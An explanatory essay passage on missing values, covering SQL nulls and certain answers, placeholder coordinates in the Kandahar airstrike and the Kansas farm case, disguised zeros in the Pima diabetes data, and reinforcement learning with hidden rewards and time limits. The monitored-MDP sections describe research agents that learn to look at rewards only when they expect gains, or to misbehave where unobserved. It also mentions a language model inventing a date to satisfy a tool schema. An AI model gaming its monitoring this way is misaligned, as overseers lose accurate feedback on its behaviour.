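Database theorists usually judge a query's result by its *certain answers*, the ones that are true whatever the missing values turn out to be. In the bookshop, suppose the missing order number is one of the three on file.

| Missing number | Unpaid orders |
|---|---|
| Ord1 | Ord2, Ord3 |
| Ord2 | Ord3 |
| Ord3 | Ord2 |

No order appears in all three rows, so there are no certain answers, and the empty result from NOT IN is correct by this standard. If Q is the query, D the database and v a way of replacing every null in D with a value, the definition for ordinary answers without nulls is:

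certain(Q, D) = { a : a is in Q(v(D)) for every v }

Yet it is certain that at least one order is unpaid, since every row of the table contains one. A list of certain answers cannot express this. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes everything that is true under all the fillings from the answer a database can return, which may convey only part of it. For the bookshop, a useful reply would be "Ord2 or Ord3, possibly both".

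Certain answers can take a very long time to compute. With 20 nulls and ten possible values for each, there are 10^20 ways to fill in the nulls. An answer is not certain if even one of these ways excludes it, but finding that one may mean searching through a huge number of others. The problem is coNP-hard, so the time needed is likely to grow faster than any fixed power of the database's size. For queries without any form of negation, an efficient method gives exactly the certain answers.

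SQL was designed for speed, and for queries with negation it can both miss certain answers and return uncertain ones. Guagliardo and Libkin report tests on a standard set of business data, with some values randomly replaced by nulls. Every query they tested returned some uncertain answers, even when only 0.5% of the values that could be null were null. They also rewrote the queries to return only certain answers, though not necessarily all of them. For half the queries, this added less than 4% to the running time. Some ran more than a thousand times faster because the database could quickly establish that there was nothing to return, while the slowest took two to four times as long as the originals.

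All of this assumes that a null stands for some value. The deposit has no order number, so it is a mistake to go through the possible numbers. Toussaint and colleagues, three of whom had worked on certain answers, argued that researchers had spent decades on a meaning of null that only a minority of users chose. Users also tended to want more rows, whereas certain answers often give fewer, and certain answers had no generally accepted definition for queries that calculate totals or averages.

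The survey is good evidence that inapplicable values deserve more research. It is weaker evidence that the earlier work was misdirected, because nearly 40% of participants used null for unknown values, and how often people use a meaning does not show how much damage is caused by mistakes in handling it. *Databases with Missing Values that are Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* (2026) repeats the criticism that certain answers are often too pessimistic and possible answers too permissive, and instead models how values come to be missing.

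### Two truth values with nulls

Libkin and Peterfreund showed that SQL could have kept nulls without a third truth value. In the simpler of their two designs, any comparison with a null is false. NOT IN checks whether the order number equals any payment's number, then reverses the result. Ord2 equals neither Ord1 nor null, so the check is false and NOT IN is true. The query returns Ord2 and Ord3, as most survey participants would probably want.

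Libkin and Peterfreund proved that this design has the same expressive power as standard SQL, meaning that every query in one version has an equivalent in the other that gives the same result on every database. The translated query is longer by at most a constant factor. To get the two-valued result of NOT IN from an existing database, for example, the translation removes nulls from the payments list and separately keeps any order whose own number is null. *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025) shows a translation in the other direction, reproducing SQL's empty result in two-valued logic with explicit checks for nulls. Libkin and Peterfreund also proved that, under mild conditions, replacing SQL's logic with one that has four or more truth values would not add expressive power.

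Switching SQL to two-valued logic would not affect most queries. Of 121 queries in two standard database speed benchmarks, 120 give the same results under both logics. Libkin and Peterfreund noted that experienced programmers wrote these queries and tend to avoid trouble with nulls, so everyday code may contain more queries whose results differ. The 57 people in their user study preferred the two-valued results by about three to one, but the margin was only 60% to 40% on whether certain pairs of queries should be equivalent.

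Wang objected that in the simpler design, NULL = NULL and NULL ≠ NULL are both false, although people expect "not equal" to be the opposite of "equal". Libkin and Peterfreund's other design fixes this case by making NULL = NULL true. Neither design fixes comparisons between a null and an ordinary value, so two-valued logic would remove the NOT IN trap but add a smaller one. For example, if the city of Dupont, one of Codd's suppliers, is unknown, a query for suppliers whose city "is not equal to London" omits Dupont, because any such comparison with a null is false. A query for suppliers of whom it is "not the case that the city equals London" includes Dupont. In standard SQL, both queries omit Dupont.

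In 2023 Libkin and Peterfreund kept nulls because "the world is not yet ready to dismiss them completely". Wang replied the same year with a proposal to remove them from SQL. Each column would become a separate table, linked to the others by a hidden row number, and a missing value would be represented by the absence of a row. Programmers could still write ordinary queries, which software would translate into standard SQL, and they could find missing values with a new keyword, MISSING.

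By 2026 Libkin had adopted a similar view. Aref and colleagues argue that query languages should have neither nulls nor a third truth value. They answer the usual objection, that splitting tables makes queries slow, by saying that the database can store the data in any form, even with nulls, as long as programmers never have to deal with them. As evidence that this is practical, they cite Rel, a language from RelationalAI, where all three work.

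Removing nulls in this way does not record why a value is missing. An absent row is no more informative than a null, which Aref and colleagues complain "hardly tells us what is going on". Neither the accountant nor a salesperson whose commission nobody had entered would have a row in the commission table. Distinguishing them would still require something like Date's extra tables.

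## Default map coordinates taken for real places

A SQL null at least shows that something is missing, but any pair of map coordinates within the normal limits is a real point on the Earth. If a device or database has no location but returns coordinates anyway, nothing on the screen distinguishes them from a measured position.

### The air strike near Kandahar

On 5 December 2001 an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a hilltop north of Kandahar, Afghanistan. American special forces and their Afghan allies held the hill. The bomb killed three Americans and a disputed number of Afghans. Flying glass cut Hamid Karzai, who became the country's interim leader the same day.

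An airman on the hill had given the B-52 coordinates that should have been those of a Taliban position. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, a Washington Post report, reconstructed the error from the account of one unnamed defence official. The airman used a handheld GPS receiver to work out the Taliban position in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy jet. The B-52's crew needed decimal degrees, so the airman did a second calculation and recorded the result. Then the battery died. With a new battery, the receiver started up showing its own position, as designed, and the airman passed that to the bomber.

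The coordinates were a valid position in the format the crew had asked for, and they were probably close to the right ones, since a target two kilometres away differs in latitude by less than 0.02 degrees. The switch between formats may have made the mistake harder to spot, because the airman would have expected the second set of figures to look different from the first. A latitude of 31 degrees 45 minutes, for example, becomes 31.75 in decimal degrees. The bomb hit the point it was given. Rasmussen (2007), in *The Wrong Target*, a thesis by a Navy commander, warned that aircraft increasingly drop weapons on coordinates supplied by someone else, which raises the risk of hitting the wrong people.

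The reports disagree on several points. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, which also relies on anonymous officials, the airman failed to re-enter the target's coordinates after the battery change. In Loeb's version, the airman had already recorded them, and it is unclear why that record did not help. *Defense Department Report, December 5* reports five Afghan deaths and an explosion about 100 metres from the troops. According to the Los Angeles Times, the bomb landed at the feet of Afghan fighters and killed about 25 of them, and PBS Frontline reports at least 23 deaths. The higher figures are more likely. A military spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that he had no reason to challenge them and that "we do not have good numbers".

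The official who spoke to Loeb called the error understandable and blamed training, saying soldiers needed to know what the receiver did after a battery change. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) blamed the design and proposed that the software check that a target is a safe distance away before transmitting it. But in the council's account, the airman changed the battery and pressed "Fire", a button neither newspaper mentions. If the airman read the numbers over the radio, as the Los Angeles Times reported, the receiver could not have made the check, because it had no input indicating that anyone would use its position as a target. Someone would have had to compare the target with the airman's position before the bomber released its weapon.

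Training is the usual remedy, but it is a weak one for a fault that appears only after a battery change in the middle of a battle. Wood, a reporter who reviewed a series of such accidents in *Grisly Accidents Call 'Precision Warfare' Into Question* (2003), found that dozens of investigations had concluded that because the equipment worked, the cause was human error. By that standard, the receiver near Kandahar would also count as working. Neither newspaper reported any change to it. Its successor uses fewer batteries and finds satellites faster, according to the U.S. Air Force's *GPS helps warfighters track 'bad guys'*, but those improvements do not settle what a receiver should show when it restarts.

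### The farm in Kansas

MaxMind sells databases that estimate the locations of internet addresses. It could place some addresses only somewhere in the United States, but its database still returned a latitude and longitude for them, in the front yard of a farmhouse near Potwin, Kansas. Kashmir Hill, who uncovered the problem for Fusion in April 2016, found that MaxMind had rounded the coordinates of the country's centre to 38 degrees north and 97 degrees west. The rounding moved the point about 250 kilometres, onto the farm.

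More than 600 million internet addresses came to share that location, according to a lawsuit that the tenants, James and Theresa Arnold, filed in August 2016. They sought more than $75,000 in damages, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. Anyone who had lost money to a scam could look up the scammer's internet address and find what seemed to be the scammer's house. Angry strangers and police officers looking for stolen cars came to the farm at all hours. Courthouse News, citing the complaint, reported that state investigators came to photograph the couple's possessions, convinced that the couple were involved in identity theft. According to the NZ Herald, the house belonged to Joyce Taylor, aged 82, whose grandfather had built it in 1902.

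These details are the couple's allegations, not court findings. They say the trouble lasted five years before Hill's article explained it. After an earlier background check, they learned that the sheriff's department received weekly reports connected with the house. According to Sophos News (2016), some of these reports concerned missing people and suicide threats. In those cases the placeholder may also have harmed the person officers were trying to find, because those who drove to the farm were searching the wrong place.

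MaxMind moved its default location to the middle of a Kansas lake, but the visits did not stop at once. Months after Hill's article, the couple's lawyer told Ars Technica (*Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm*) that sheriff's officers had last come about a month earlier. Customers keep their own copies of the database and may not update them, so a company cannot recall a placeholder after selling it.

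The lake is still a placeholder, but it is a better one because few people will believe that a thief lives in it. In the history mailing list discussion *How an internet mapping glitch turned a random Kansas farm* (2025), Ricker attributed the fault to a "not found" value that came without a separate flag for success or failure. With such a flag, a program could have hidden the pin.

MaxMind's co-founder Thomas Mather told Hill that the company had always advertised the data as accurate to a city or postal area and had never offered to locate households. But a reader who saw only a pin on a map would not have known this. MaxMind's records now include an accuracy radius, which lets a program draw a wide circle instead of a pin. The radius helps only if the program reads it, as with the verification status in HL7's allergy records.

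The company also knew which country these addresses were in. A record with "United States" in the country field and nulls for latitude and longitude would have conveyed everything it knew. A single pair of coordinates cannot represent "somewhere in this country".

### Zeros in the Pima diabetes data

The same fault occurs in data used to train predictive models. The Pima diabetes dataset has 768 records of women of Pima heritage living near Phoenix, Arizona, and machine learning students often use it to practise predicting who has diabetes. mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the documentation for a widely used copy, points out that the dataset has missing values, although the index of the repository that distributes it lists none. Some of the women have a recorded blood pressure or body mass index of 0, which is impossible in a living person.

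| Measurement | Zeros | Average with zeros | Average without zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 5 | 120.9 | 121.7 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 35 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| Skin fold thickness | 227 | 20.5 | 29.2 |
| Insulin | 374 | 79.8 | 155.5 |
| Body mass index | 11 | 32.0 | 32.5 |

All of these are unknown values, since every patient has a blood pressure, measured or not. But 111 women also have a 0 in the column for number of pregnancies, which is plausible. A program that treated every 0 as missing would delete those zeros too, so whoever cleans the data has to know what each column means. The corrected version in mlbench replaces the impossible zeros with R's marker for missing data and leaves the pregnancy counts unchanged.

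In *The Problem of Disguised Missing Data* (2006), Ronald Pearson called placeholders like these *disguised missing data*, whether they stand for unknown, inapplicable or otherwise unspecified values. Belen and Temizel explain in *A Framework to Detect Disguised Missing Data* (2010) that they arise when a form or file has no explicit code for "missing". For example, when a web form requires a place and date of birth, many people leave the first item in each menu selected, so the company records many customers as born in Alabama on 1 January.

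A zero that stands for a missing value can reverse the slope of a regression line. Suppose three patients have body mass indexes of 20, 30 and 40 and glucose readings of 100, 110 and 120. The best-fitting line rises by 1 for each unit of body mass index. A fourth patient has a reading of 130 and a true index of 50, which is on that line, but nobody measured the index and the file contains 0. The best-fitting line through the four recorded points now falls by about 0.29 per unit, so it predicts lower glucose for patients with a higher index. One zero would matter much less among hundreds of patients, but nearly half the insulin readings in the Pima data are zeros. Hua and Pei (2007), in *Cleaning disguised missing data*, warn of serious bias in regressions like this one, and in correlations and hypothesis tests.

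Testing the model may not expose the problem, because developers usually take the test patients from the same file. If a clinic measured insulin mainly in patients who seemed ill, a 0 would suggest that the doctor was not worried, and the model could use it to predict well. The same model could then fail at a hospital that measures everyone's insulin.

### Why ordinary checks miss a placeholder

A *type check* confirms that a latitude is a number, and a *range check* confirms that it lies between −90 and 90. The farm's latitude of 38 passes both, as does any other placeholder chosen from the legal values. A range check can even make matters worse, because it rejects a placeholder such as 999 and so pushes the designer towards a believable number. A latitude of 999 would alert most readers, as Date's declared default of "???" does for a city. When a language model invents a return date to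 satisfy a tool's schema, the date passes the checks in the same way.

Codes such as 999 have a drawback even where the checks allow them. Guidance for researchers from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2023) advises against both 999 and −999 because many programs do not recognise them as missing. It also rules out 0.

Someone who holds the whole dataset can sometimes find a placeholder by counting. Let m be the share of records with no real value, all of which receive the placeholder p, and let t be the share of real values that happen to equal p. The probability that a record containing p is a missing one is:

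P(missing | p) = m / (m + (1 − m)t)

If 5% of customers skip their date of birth and the form records 1 January, then t is about 1/365 and the probability that a recorded 1 January is a placeholder is about 95%. If 5% skip a question about sex and the form records "female", t is about 1/2 and the probability is only about 10%. The first placeholder produces an obvious spike in birthdays, while the second raises the share of women from 50% to 52.5%, which looks like ordinary variation.

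Hua and Pei point out that methods that search for outliers fail in the second case. They instead look for a value shared by records that, as a group, resemble the whole dataset. People who were really born in Alabama live mostly in the South, while customers who skipped the question live all over the country. This method works only if the people who skip a question are typical, so it could miss the Pima zeros if the clinic had a reason for leaving out certain patients.

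The people most likely to act on a placeholder often have the least chance of recognising it. MaxMind could see that hundreds of millions of addresses mapped to one front yard, but the police officers who went to the farm couldn't detect this by counting, because an officer had looked up only one address and seen one pin. The airman near Kandahar likewise had one reading and no time to compare it with anything.

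A bad value sometimes causes an immediate failure, though seldom in the part of the system where someone entered it. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, recounts that an officer calibrating a fuel valve on the warship USS Yorktown typed a 0 into a database to overwrite a bad value. The database accepted the 0, and the ship's entire control and navigation network went down.

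### When leaving the value out is dangerous

The receiver started with its own position for a good reason: a soldier who is lost, or who needs a helicopter for the wounded, has to know that position at once. Rescue helicopters flew to the hill after the bombing, and whoever called them would have needed to give much the same coordinates that the bomb had been sent to. A receiver that stayed blank until someone had confirmed several settings might have prevented the strike, but it might also have delayed the rescue.

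An accident at Warsaw airport in 1993 shows the danger of withholding a function when information is missing. The software of an Airbus A320 blocked reverse thrust, which helps slow a plane after landing, unless it received pulses from the turning wheels. The rule was meant to prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. But the plane slid on a film of water on the runway, and its wheels did not turn. Without pulses, the software treated the plane as still flying, and the plane overran the runway. Two people died. Jackson, who describes his account as simplified, argues that the designers should have stated the requirement in terms of being on the ground, which might have led someone to question whether wheel pulses reliably indicated this.

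Software that controls reverse thrust must either allow it or block it, so it needs a default, and the designers have to weigh which error is worse. A screen has more options, and the receiver could have shown its own position under a clear label and left a separate target field empty until the airman filled it in. This would not have helped an airman too hurried to read the label, but anyone who needed rescuing could still have read their position from the screen.

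MaxMind could also have left the coordinates blank, but that would have caused some problems for its customers. A program that expects two numbers may crash when it receives none, or it may convert each blank to 0. Those zeros put the address at latitude 0 and longitude 0, in the Atlantic off West Africa. So many faulty records end up there that mapmakers call the spot Null Island.

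## Reinforcement learning with hidden rewards and interrupted episodes

In reinforcement learning, recording a missing number as zero can change what an agent learns to do. The number may be a reward the agent earned but did not see, or the value of everything that would have followed if an episode (one run of the task from start to reset) had continued.

An agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of all its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, the return is:

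G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its weight for each step of delay. An agent that receives a reward of 1 on every step forever has a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

The agent cannot wait forever to find out its return, so it keeps an estimate for each state (each situation it can be in) and corrects it after every step. It moves the estimate towards a target:

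target = reward + γ × (estimate for the next state)

Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, because the agent uses one estimate to correct another. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state and builds the target from the reward and the estimate for the best action in the next state. Either part can be missing, because the agent may not see the reward or the episode may stop before there is a next step.

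### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that learns from its owner's feedback, which is positive when it cleans dishes and negative when it spills water. When the owner is out, the robot gets no feedback, but a spill is still bad. The reward exists but the robot does not observe it, so it is an unknown value.

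The model has two parts. The *environment* has states, actions and rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The *monitor* has its own states, such as whether a sensor is on, and its own actions, such as the agent asking for feedback, and using it can carry a penalty. A monitor function takes the environment's reward and the state of the monitor, and outputs what the agent sees, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable reward". The agent aims to maximise the return from all the rewards, including those it never sees.

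The symbol ⊥ means that the agent does not observe the reward for an action, which could be 1 or −10, for example. This differs from a reward of 0, which means that the action earned nothing.

Instead of using the marker, a designer could try treating the owner's reaction on returning home as a delayed reward for the spill. Parisi and colleagues point out that this fails if the water dries first, or if the robot learns to spill only where the owner will not notice.

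### Counting a hidden reward as zero

Ordinary Q-learning needs a number in place of ⊥. Parisi and colleagues show the danger of using 0, the obvious choice, in an example with three places, A, B and C. Moving between A and B gives a reward of −10 in one direction and 2 in the other. Moving between B and C gives −1 in one direction and 1 in the other. On each move, the agent can choose whether to see the reward, and there is no penalty for seeing it.

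If the agent counts ⊥ as 0, it ranks an unobserved loss of 10 above an observed loss of 1. It can keep any loss out of its calculations by not observing the reward, so it learns to observe the reward only when it expects a gain.

| Round trip | Real total | Total if the agent sees only the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | −8 | 2 |
| Between B and C | 0 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes back and forth between A and B, estimating a gain of 2 per trip when it actually loses 8.

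A monitor can also mislead the agent without hiding any rewards. Developers often clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping turns the loss of 10 into a loss of 1 and the gain of 2 into a gain of 1, so both round trips seem to total 0.

The same thing happened in tests on a grid of nine cells. The goal gave a reward of 1, some cells gave −10, and asking to see a reward carried a penalty of 0.2. The best plan was to avoid the −10 cells and never ask. The agent that counted ⊥ as 0 walked straight over those cells without asking. It asked only at the goal, where it could record the reward of 1 by accepting the 0.2 penalty.

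Other stand-in numbers also did poorly. A very low one would deter the agent from entering harmful cells without seeing their rewards, but it would also make every other step with an unseen reward look terrible. With a stand-in of −10, the agent would ask all the time, because giving up 0.2 to see a harmless reward of 0 would seem worthwhile. No single stand-in worked for the delivery agent in the first section either.

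Another option is to skip the update whenever the agent receives ⊥, much as SQL's SUM skips nulls. This avoids inventing a reward, but the agent never learns how good an unmonitored move is, and in the tests it ended up asking on every step. On a four-step route, asking every time would use up 0.8 of the 1 point at the goal. In another version of the grid, the agent had to press a button to turn monitoring on or off. Whenever monitoring was off, the agent that skipped updates moved at random, because it had never updated its estimates for that situation. Skipping also discards information the agent did see, such as the penalty for monitoring.

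The method that worked in all three versions of the grid was to estimate the missing reward. The agent kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each state, and used that average whenever it received ⊥. The average does not depend on monitoring, so once the agent has seen that a cell carries a penalty of 10, it avoids that cell when unmonitored too. Like Reiter's airline system, the agent uses an assumption without storing it as a fact, because only rewards it has seen change the average.

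Parisi and colleagues proved that this method eventually learns the best plan if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to reach every combination of environment and monitor states from every other, and it must be able to see each reward at least some of the time. The monitor must also never show a false number, which rules out clipping. Hidden rewards still slow learning. When the rewards were noisy, an agent that saw all of them learned up to twice as fast.

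### Searching for hidden rewards

An agent can't use an average of past rewards until it has observed some rewards. Many agents explore by *optimism*. They start with high estimates for everything they have not tried, choose the action with the highest estimate, and lower that estimate if the reward falls short of it.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how optimistic initial estimates can fail. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the other. It can see the coins' values only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. Both coins start with the same high estimate, so the agent takes the left one, which is closer. It receives ⊥, meaning the reward is hidden, so the estimate stays high and the agent goes left again in the next episode. It never pushes the button because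 doing so appears to bring only a penalty.

Their solution is to explore without using the reward estimates at all. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. If t is the number of steps so far and N is the smallest count, it computes:

β = (log t) / N

When β is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for the action it has tried least. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, for example, the agent must have tried every action at least 7 times to stop exploring at step 1,000, but only 14 times at step 1,000,000, so it spends less and less of its time exploring. To find its way to a rarely tried action, the agent learns a second set of estimates in which the only reward is for reaching that action. It can always see this reward because it knows which state it is in and what it has just done.

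The tests used small simulated worlds, including a grid with quicksand and toxic clouds and a river whose current pushed the agent back. In each world, a large reward of 1 competed with smaller ones of 0.1 that were easier to reach. Five monitors hid the rewards in different ways:

- One hid each non-zero reward half the time, at random.
- One showed a reward only if the agent paid 0.2 to ask.
- One had a button that turned monitoring on, at 0.2 per step.
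- One had several experts, of whom only one was available at a time.
- One required a correct sequence of paid actions, and a mistake sent the agent back to the start of the sequence.

Over 100 runs of each combination, the new method was the only one of six that learned the best plan in the great majority of runs for every combination. Pure optimism did best when the agent saw every reward and nothing happened by chance. But it settled on worse plans when rewards were hidden at random, even though the agent faced no penalty for seeing them and didn't have to do anything to see them. The new method's main limitation is that the agent needs a separate count for every action in every state. That is practical in a small grid but not for a robot with a camera, which hardly ever sees the same image twice.

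### Rewards that the agent can never see

Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, for example because no sensor covers part of a house. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that can go left, up or right. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never finds out which.

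They adopt a cautious rule that Parisi and colleagues had suggested. Let M be the set of all reward functions that fit everything the agent could ever observe. The agent should follow the plan π that does best in the worst case:

maximise over π: the smallest return of π under any reward function in M

Here the agent should take the gold. The rule resembles the certain answers of database theory, which hold whatever values replace the nulls. It also needs a lower bound on hidden rewards, since otherwise the worst case would be unbounded.

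If the agent were this cautious from the start, it would never explore. It has seen no rewards at first, so every action would seem to lead to a snake. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore use two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward wherever it has never seen one. In an "observe" episode, it ignores the ordinary rewards and earns a bonus for trying to uncover an unseen one. The bonus depends on how likely another attempt is to succeed. After n failed attempts, the agent uses this upper limit for the probability:

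1 − e^(−c/n)

A larger c makes the agent more persistent. With c = 3, the limit is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up even though it is never told that a reward is permanently hidden.

In the main test, a grid contained a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1 and a snake that carried a penalty of 10. Other cells also carried a penalty of 10, but the agent never saw it. To see the other rewards, the agent had to turn on a monitor, which carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. In a harder version, the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, even when it was on.

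On average over 30 runs, the new method learned to reach the chest and avoid the hidden losses in both versions. The earlier method, which seeks out the least-tried action, kept entering the cells with those losses because nothing corrected its initial random guesses about them. In the harder version, an agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps. Kazemipour and colleagues also ran both methods on 48 combinations of worlds and monitors from the earlier research. The new method did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

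The grid with hidden losses is weaker evidence for caution than it seems, because the hidden cells held the lowest possible reward and assuming the worst was therefore correct. If one had held a second treasure chest, the cautious agent would have missed it. The paper acknowledges that the earlier method would also learn to avoid hidden losses if its initial guesses were low enough. The advantage in the other 48 tests does not depend on this choice of hidden cells.

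An agent can also guess hidden rewards from similar cases instead of assuming the worst. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the table of averages with a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one state to similar-looking states. Their simulated robot received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. When it could see rewards only in the left half of a room, it watered the plants in the right half about as well as those in the left half. With a table of averages, the rewards in the right half would have stayed unknown.

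The same ability caused mistakes when the right half also contained cacti, which carried a 1-point penalty for watering. The robot had never observed that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks from different random starting points. The networks' predictions should be mostly similar for familiar plants and differ for new ones. At each planning step, the program drew ten networks and improved the plan according to the most pessimistic one. In a room with both familiar and unfamiliar plants, the cautious robot watered the familiar ones slightly more often than the ordinary robot had. It watered one unfamiliar type only a fifth as often, down from about four times per episode. This is an improvement if the new plants are like cacti, but if they need water, some will dry out.

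### Terminated and truncated episodes

When an episode stops, the target is missing the estimate for the next state. The correct way to handle this depends on why the episode stopped.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, and it estimates its total future reward while upright at 100. If it falls and the episode ends, it will earn nothing more. If it is still upright after 1,000 steps and the program resets it to practise from a new position, it could have gone on earning rewards, so the future had a value that the robot did not observe.

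| Why the episode stopped | Target for the last step |
|---|---|
| The robot fell | 1 |
| The program reached its time limit | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 |

If the program confuses the two, it tells the agent that standing upright at the time limit is worth 1 instead of 100. The error then spreads to earlier states, because their targets depend on later estimates. Suppose all upright positions look the same to the agent and each episode lasts 200 steps. One update in 200 then leaves out the future, and the estimate v settles where

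v = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × v

This gives an estimate of about 67 instead of 100. An agent can sometimes tolerate estimates that are too low everywhere, since it only compares them. But time limits lower some estimates more than others, especially for states that the agent usually reaches late in an episode.

Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, is a standard interface between learning programs and simulated environments. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the Gymnasium documentation, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. An episode is *terminated* if it reaches an end that belongs to the task, such as success, failure or a fall, and *truncated* if something outside the task cuts it short.

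A time limit can be a termination or a truncation. A football match ends after a set time, so its final whistle is a termination, and a player needs to know how much time is left. A limit that a developer adds to a walking task for convenience is a truncation. Farama also counts a robot leaving its permitted area as a truncation, because the boundary is a physical restriction and not part of the task. Falling off a cliff at the same place would be a termination.

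Early versions of Gym used a single signal, "done", for both cases. Like SQL's null, it showed that something had stopped without showing why. The reason was available in a separate field, but many programs never read it. HL7's allergy records had the same weakness. A typical learning program computed:

target = reward + γ × (1 − done) × (estimate for the next state)

Whenever "done" was 1, this set the future to zero, whether the robot had fallen or merely run out of time.

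Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" handled time limits correctly. DQN is a widely used form of Q-learning with neural networks, and the correct tutorial came from Google's TensorFlow Agents project. Four tutorials are a small sample, but beginners probably copy the top results more than any others.

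Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The correct formula uses "terminated" where the old one used "done". Both signals can be true at once, for example if the robot falls on the last permitted step. In that case there is no future reward to estimate, and the formula correctly omits the estimate.

The change deliberately broke old programs, which were written to handle four results from each step and now received five. The developers had considered a version of "done" that carried the extra information but still worked as an ordinary true-or-false value. They rejected it because old programs would have kept running without using the new information, so programmers would have had no reason to fix them. They also considered having the environment return the discount factor for each step, as TensorFlow Agents does, with 0 at a true ending. They objected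 that this would again make it hard to tell which tutorials had been updated, and that discounting is part of the learning method, not the environment.

The change broke old programs, and the developers provided a compatibility tool for environments in the old style. But it seems to have been the right choice, because experience with the extra field had already shown that programmers overlook information they do not have to use.

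Separate signals for termination and truncation are not enough if the program loses the episode's last state. When developers run many copies of an environment at once, a copy may reset itself within the same step that ends an episode and return the first state of the next one. Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* explains that Gymnasium then keeps the old episode's last state in a separate field. A program that ignores this field could correctly recognise a truncation but estimate the value of the wrong state.

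### Experiments with time limits

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when programs handle the limit correctly. In one experiment, an agent on a grid could reach a goal worth 50 in one corner or a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, staying put cost nothing, and every episode stopped after three steps. They compared three agents:

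| How the agent treated the limit | What it learned |
|---|---|
| As an ending, without knowing the time left | Head for the nearest goal, even with too little time |
| As part of the task, knowing the time left | Head for the nearest goal if there was time, otherwise stay put |
| As an interruption, estimating the future | Always head for the goal worth 50 |

The second and third agents were each right about a different task. If the three steps are all the agent will ever have, moving towards a goal it cannot reach only loses points. If the limit exists only to vary the agent's training, the agent should learn the way to the larger prize.

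The difference also appeared in a simulated one-legged robot that earned rewards for hopping forward. With information about its 300-step limit, the robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain extra distance. This was sensible for a 300-step episode but would have ended in a fall if the episode had continued. When Pardo and colleagues treated the time limit as an interruption, the robot learned from training episodes of only 200 steps to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

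In another task, agents controlled a ball that pushed a cube to a series of targets. They trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and then had 1,000 steps to reach as many as they could. The agent that estimated future reward at each time limit reached far more targets than the standard one.

Mishandled time limits also seem to explain part of an earlier finding. Many agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, and Zhang and Sutton had found that storing more steps could make learning much worse. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result on one of the same grids. When they then corrected only the treatment of time limits, the number of stored steps made almost no difference. They attribute the original problem to old steps that treat time limits as endings, which become misleading because the states in which an agent runs out of time change as it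 improves. The result comes from a single small grid, so it does not show that storing many steps is harmless in general.

The agent's estimate of future reward from an episode's last state may be bad. If every episode starts in the same place and stops after 50 steps, the agent may never act from the places it reaches at step 50, so its estimates for them will stay close to guesses. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied positions.

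### When a true ending counts as zero

After a true ending there are no more rewards, so the future reward is an inapplicable value. Designers usually treat the ending as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives a reward of 0 on every step. Zero is the natural choice for a sum because it adds nothing, just as the accountant's inapplicable commission adds nothing to total income. But an agent compares ending with carrying on, so the effect of the zero depends on whether carrying on is worth more or less than zero.

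Suppose a robot in a maze can fall into a pit after 2 steps, reach the exit after 20 steps and collect a prize of 10, or wander until the task ends after 100 steps. For simplicity, ignore discounting. The designer also gives the robot a fixed reward on every step:

| Reward per step | Pit | Exit | Wandering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −10 | −100 | Pit |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Exit |
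| +1 | 2 | 30 | 100 | Wandering |

Each row uses the same maze and prize. A designer might choose −1 per step to make the robot hurry, but falling into the pit is the quickest way to stop losing points. With +1 per step, the robot avoids the exit because leaving would stop it from collecting points. If every episode lasted 100 steps, adding the same amount to each step would change all the totals equally and leave the best choice the same. The added amount matters here only because some episodes are shorter and their missing steps count as zero.

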